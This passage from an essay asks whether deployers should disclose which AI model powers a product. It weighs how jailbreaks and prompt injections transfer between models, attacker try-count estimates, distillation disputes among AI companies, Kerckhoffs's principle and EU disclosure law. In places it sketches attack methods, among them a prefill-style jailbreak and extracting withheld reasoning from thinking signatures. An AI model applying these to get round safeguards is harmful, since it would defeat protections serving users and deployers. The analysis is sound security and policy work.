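The name is worth less if an attack made for one model also works on others. Let t be the probability that an attack made for the wrong model works anyway. The average number of tries for a guessing attacker is then

100 × Σ (1 − k/42)(1 − t)^k

where k runs from 0 to 41. Each term is the probability that the attacker has tried k models without success, which requires that the right model was not among them and that none of the k attacks carried over.

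| Chance that an attack carries over | Tries when guessing | Tries after correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,150 | 108 |
| 10% | 788 | 108 |
| 43% | 225 | 108 |
| 82.5% | 121 | 108 |
| 100% | 100 | 108 |

In the last row, identifying the model wastes eight tries.

The 82.5% comes from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), which tested *prompt injections* on web agents, models that browse and act for a user. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as a web page. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, with a high of 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but many that worked on weaker models failed on the strongest. An attacker can therefore develop an injection on the most resistant model available and expect it to work on most others, without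 knowing which model a product runs.

*Jailbreaks* are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The survey *SoK* (2026) tested jailbreaks built on one model against another. The most transferable method, which exploits language models' tendency to continue from a given opening such as "sure", succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Several other methods succeeded more often on the second model than on the one they were built for, which the survey links to weaker safeguards in the second model. Keeping the model's name secret is therefore likely to give less protection to a deployer that rents a small, cheap model.

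These percentages are only rough inputs for the table. The web-agent figure counts only injections that had already worked on GPT-5, the jailbreak figure comes from the best of many methods, and both are averages over particular sets of models. The calculation also treats each failure as independent, but when an attack developed on one stand-in fails against a product, a similar attack developed on another is more likely to fail too.

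*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) gives a reason the hidden model's name may still matter. It covered 20 open-weight models, which form 380 ordered pairs, and measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The prediction was better for pairs of more similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer, but no similar pair had low transfer.

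An attacker can therefore do well with a close relative of the hidden model. A deployer that admits to using "a Llama model" and conceals only the version has revealed most of what an attacker wants. Fine-tuned models are probably also vulnerable to many attacks that work on their parent models, unless the additional training was as heavy as Composer 2's.

In the calculation, knowing the model's name cuts the effort of a jailbreak by about half, but barely reduces the effort of an injection developed on a strong model. The twentyfold reduction appears only when attacks don't transfer. In practice, the name was still useful to the researchers who attacked an email assistant.

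### Copying

A deployer or provider may also want secrecy to prevent copying. In 2020, Berkeley researchers Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song copied translation services without needing the models' names, architecture or internal scores. They proposed a defence in which the service alters some translations to mislead a copy model, but it made the translations slightly worse and slower to produce.

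Training one model on another's outputs is now usually called *distillation*, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In 2026 it became a diplomatic dispute. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

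The US government made similar accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. It named six companies and described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. On 30 September, Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had then also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

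Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credited original changes to the architecture, DW reports. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the separate accusation that it had relayed its users' requests to Claude, and DeepSeek had not replied, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

China's commerce ministry responded on the industry's behalf in a July statement, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry complained that the accusations lack evidence, have no legal basis and apply a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. CSET comments that the ministry rejected the charge while arguing that the practice was common in both countries. In *China dismisses US AI distillation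 claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the ministry repeated its objections after the September advisory.

The two governments agree on more than their language suggests. The ministry calls distillation a neutral technique, and Kratsios has praised "legitimate AI distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to large-scale, covert copying. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, 林 reports. The disagreement is about whether the Chinese companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service, and how much their models gained.

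As with the relayed requests, the public evidence on those points comes mostly from the accusers. The claim about Kimi K3 is weaker than Anthropic's own claims. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Anthropic's September account doesn't settle the matter either, because it describes campaigns against its Opus models and just one attempt on Fable, which it attributes to Zhipu, not Moonshot. US officials may have other information, but they have not published it.

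Later claims about GPT-6 Astra have the same weakness. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) attributes them largely to anonymous sources and American AI companies and notes that no public technical evidence confirms them.

In September the Chinese robotics company JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its systems. Wright (2026), in *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else*, calls this the first known case of a Chinese developer accusing an American one, and finds it ironic that companies which trained their models on other people's work now complain of theft. Fortune (2026) similarly points to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors who had accused it of downloading pirated books. The comparison is relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but not to whether the copying took place.

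Even if every accusation is true, concealing model names in products would have prevented almost none of this copying. The accused companies mostly used accounts that called Claude or GPT directly, so they had to specify the model. They wanted its outputs, especially its reasoning.

Anthropic already withholds one internal result, Claude's reasoning. Its servers return a "thinking signature", a coded reference to the full reasoning that Claude can use later in the same conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. It also says that a company it does not name sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

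If this account is accurate, withholding the reasoning made the copiers do much more work but did not stop them. It also suggests that a model's internal results deserve more protection than its name. A deployer that shows users a rented model's full reasoning, or keeps it in a log, may be giving copiers what the provider tried to withhold. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and some intermediaries had logged and sold their users' conversations.

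### Secrecy and delay

The classic objection to relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret. Engineers now call this *Kerckhoffs's principle*. Too many people know how a system works for its design to stay secret, and replacing the design takes much longer than choosing a new key.

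A model's name would make a poor secret key. The deployer's engineers, the provider, the gateway company and perhaps a monitoring company know it, and testers can often work it out from the assistant's answers. After a leak, the lamp shop could replace the secret only by changing the model, rewriting its instructions and testing the assistant again. A deployer that relies on secrecy may also neglect the faults that make the name useful to attackers, such as an assistant's ability to issue refunds on a customer's instruction alone.

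Anthropic goes further and says "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because attackers can use AI to make sense of unusual systems quickly. It was writing about computers connected to the internet, but the point partly applies to hidden model names, because an attacker can have an AI agent ask the eight questions, compare the answers and try published attacks.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers that would survive exposure, but did not tell armies to publish them. Good ciphers do survive exposure, but no one knows how to build a language model that resists every jailbreak and prompt injection once the attacker knows how it works. When defences are imperfect, secrecy has some value even if it only delays the attacker.

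How long secrecy delays an attack depends on the attacker. At 50 messages a day from one account, 2,150 tries on the lamp shop's assistant would take 43 days, and 108 tries would take three. The shop might notice the attack in the extra 40 days, or change its model for other reasons. But if attacks carry over 43% of the time, guessing takes 225 tries, or five days, so secrecy delays the attack by only two days. An attacker who prepares elsewhere needs only a day either way.

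The reply is much more convincing for scores. A score from the shop's refund classifier is private to the shop, and an attacker can't get an equivalent by downloading a public model. The shop can keep the score on its own server and move the threshold if it suspects someone has learned it. In these respects a score resembles a key more than a name does, although a patient attacker can still learn from the decisions.

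Kerckhoffs's principle is best applied in testing. The shop should assume that attackers know it uses Heron and test how well the assistant resists them. It can still hide details afterwards, but it should not rely on them staying hidden.

### What honest users lose

Suppose researchers publish a prompt injection that works on Heron. A business that knows its email assistant runs on Heron can ask the deployer for a fix and disconnect the assistant from its mailboxes until it gets one, while a business that doesn't know has to hope the deployer acts. Attackers need this knowledge less, because they can try the injection on any assistant they can reach and see whether it works.

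Users also have an interest in knowing who receives their data. Anthropic says that one engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who thought the model was Kimi, gave Claude internal code and working login details from several other companies. 林 advises businesses to ask a supplier which companies process their requests, when the service switches models, where it stores data, and whether it trains on that data.

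Users cannot tell from a model's name where their data goes. A product built on Kimi K2.5 might send it to Moonshot or to an American host such as Fireworks, or keep it on the deployer's own server. Users concerned about privacy need to know which company runs the model, and may not care which model it is.

A business may also want to know whether a product could suddenly lose its model. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies that stole American technology could face sanctions and trade restrictions. DW notes that Moonshot could lose access to American chips, software and cloud services. Customers of a product built on Moonshot's models would have reason to ask the deployer for a fallback.

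Researchers need to know the exact model version because others can't repeat an experiment on a model they can't identify. The audited resellers created this problem for 187 papers. Developers want credit for their models and want their licences enforced. With Composer 2, this became an issue only because someone intercepted a model name.

Deployers have their own commercial reasons for not disclosing which model they use. A rival could copy a good choice of model, and customers might object to the price if they knew how cheap the model was. Some of these reasons are legitimate, but a deployer that presents them as security concerns is misleading its users.

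Most customers of a lamp shop would have no use for the name Heron, so they lose little when it is hidden. The few who would use it are mainly businesses, researchers and auditors. They can run the same fingerprinting tests as attackers, but they need a reliable answer, whereas an attacker can act on a guess and try again if it is wrong. Hiding names can therefore harm these users more than it hinders a capable attacker, which is the reverse of the fourth claim in the case for limits. That claim is stronger for scores, because hiding them deprives an honest customer only of an explanation that the shop could give in words.

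### What the law requires

In the European Union, and under federal law in the United States, users have no general legal right to know the name of the model behind a product. EU law entitles some businesses to that information and gives individuals a way to identify some suppliers.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them for firms that build products on them. Northlake would have to document its model for the lamp shop. An annex lists the required contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the largest input it accepts, and information about its training data. The Act protects trade secrets, so Northlake would have some room to withhold details. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Act exempts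 models under free and open-source licences unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

The lamp shop does not have to pass any of this on to customers. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, but it does not require them to say which model the system uses. "You are chatting with an AI assistant" would satisfy the requirement.

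Model developers also have to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary has a field for any earlier general-purpose model that the developer modified, so the public can sometimes learn which model a newer one was built from. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as a developer if its further training used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Cursor appears to exceed that threshold with Composer 2, since it says its further training used about three times as much computing as the base model's training. A deployer that rents a model and only writes a system prompt would not count as a developer and would not have to publish a summary.

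Data protection law offers another route. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell people who receives their personal data, though it may list only categories, such as "AI service providers". In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person who asks is normally entitled to know who the recipients are. A customer who typed personal details into the lamp shop's assistant could therefore ask who received them and learn about Northlake, but not Heron. If the shop ran an open-weight model on its own computers, there might be no outside recipient to name.

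The EU and the United States both have laws against deceptive trading, which may apply when a company names the wrong model. If Moonshot did present Claude's answers as Kimi's, deception would be the more natural complaint for a customer to make. A company that says nothing about its model is harder to challenge. A licence can require more disclosure, as Kimi K2.5's does for large products, but the company's duty is to the licensor, and users generally can't enforce it.

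### Naming the model and withholding the rest

The case for withholding is strongest for internal results. Scores and log-probabilities give an attacker information that no public model can supply, and the full text of a model's reasoning is valuable to anyone trying to copy the model. Ordinary users seldom need either. The lamp shop should explain a refused refund in words, such as "the photo does not show the damage", and keep the number 0.4212 for its staff. The shop should not delete the number, because staff and auditors need it to check whether the classifier treats customers fairly.

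The argument for limiting disclosure is weaker for the model's identity and lineage. A capable attacker can often discover them anyway, so publishing them saves the attacker little work. Knowing them also helps an attacker only moderately if attacks carry over well from one model to another. Business customers and researchers have several good uses for this information. The deployer should name the model, the company that runs it and, for a modified model, the original. It should also give the version and the date of the last change, because withholding the version would do little to protect the product and would make research results hard to repeat.

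The case for disclosing architecture and settings is mixed. If the underlying model is open-weight, anyone who knows its name can look up its architecture, so hiding the architecture achieves nothing once the name is known. If the model is closed, the architecture is the provider's secret, and the deployer may have agreed not to disclose it. Temperature and similar settings help researchers repeat experiments, but they also help testers identify the chip or the inference engine. A deployer could reasonably give these settings to researchers and business customers who ask, without publishing them.

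Most details of the inference system can stay private. The engine's name and version help an attacker look up security flaws, and a customer who wants the engine kept up to date can make that a condition of the contract. The exception is a change that may affect the answers, such as quantization, which rounds the model's parameters. A provider can disclose quantization without revealing which engine or chips it uses.

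The lamp shop could do this with two sentences on a help page: "Our assistant runs on Heron 3 Small, a Northlake model that we have trained further on customer returns. Northlake processes your messages in Germany." The shop would keep the claim scores, the refund threshold, the error messages and the engine's version to itself. An attacker would no longer have to ask eight questions to identify Heron, or risk getting it wrong. Customers could also test the shop's statement and hold the shop to it.

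Publicly naming the model makes less sense for spam filters and fraud detectors, because the people most interested in which model they use are often trying to deceive it. Their makers can instead tell the organisations that buy the product, under a contract that restricts what those organisations pass on. Anonymity is also reasonable for a temporary preview such as Ox Alpha, since its page said the developer was unnamed and people could decide whether to send it their data. An assistant with access to email or payments is a harder case, because delaying attackers even briefly could matter if a successful prompt injection would do serious harm. But its users also have the most to lose from a known fault they haven't been told about, so the deployer should at least name the model to the businesses that connect their accounts to it.
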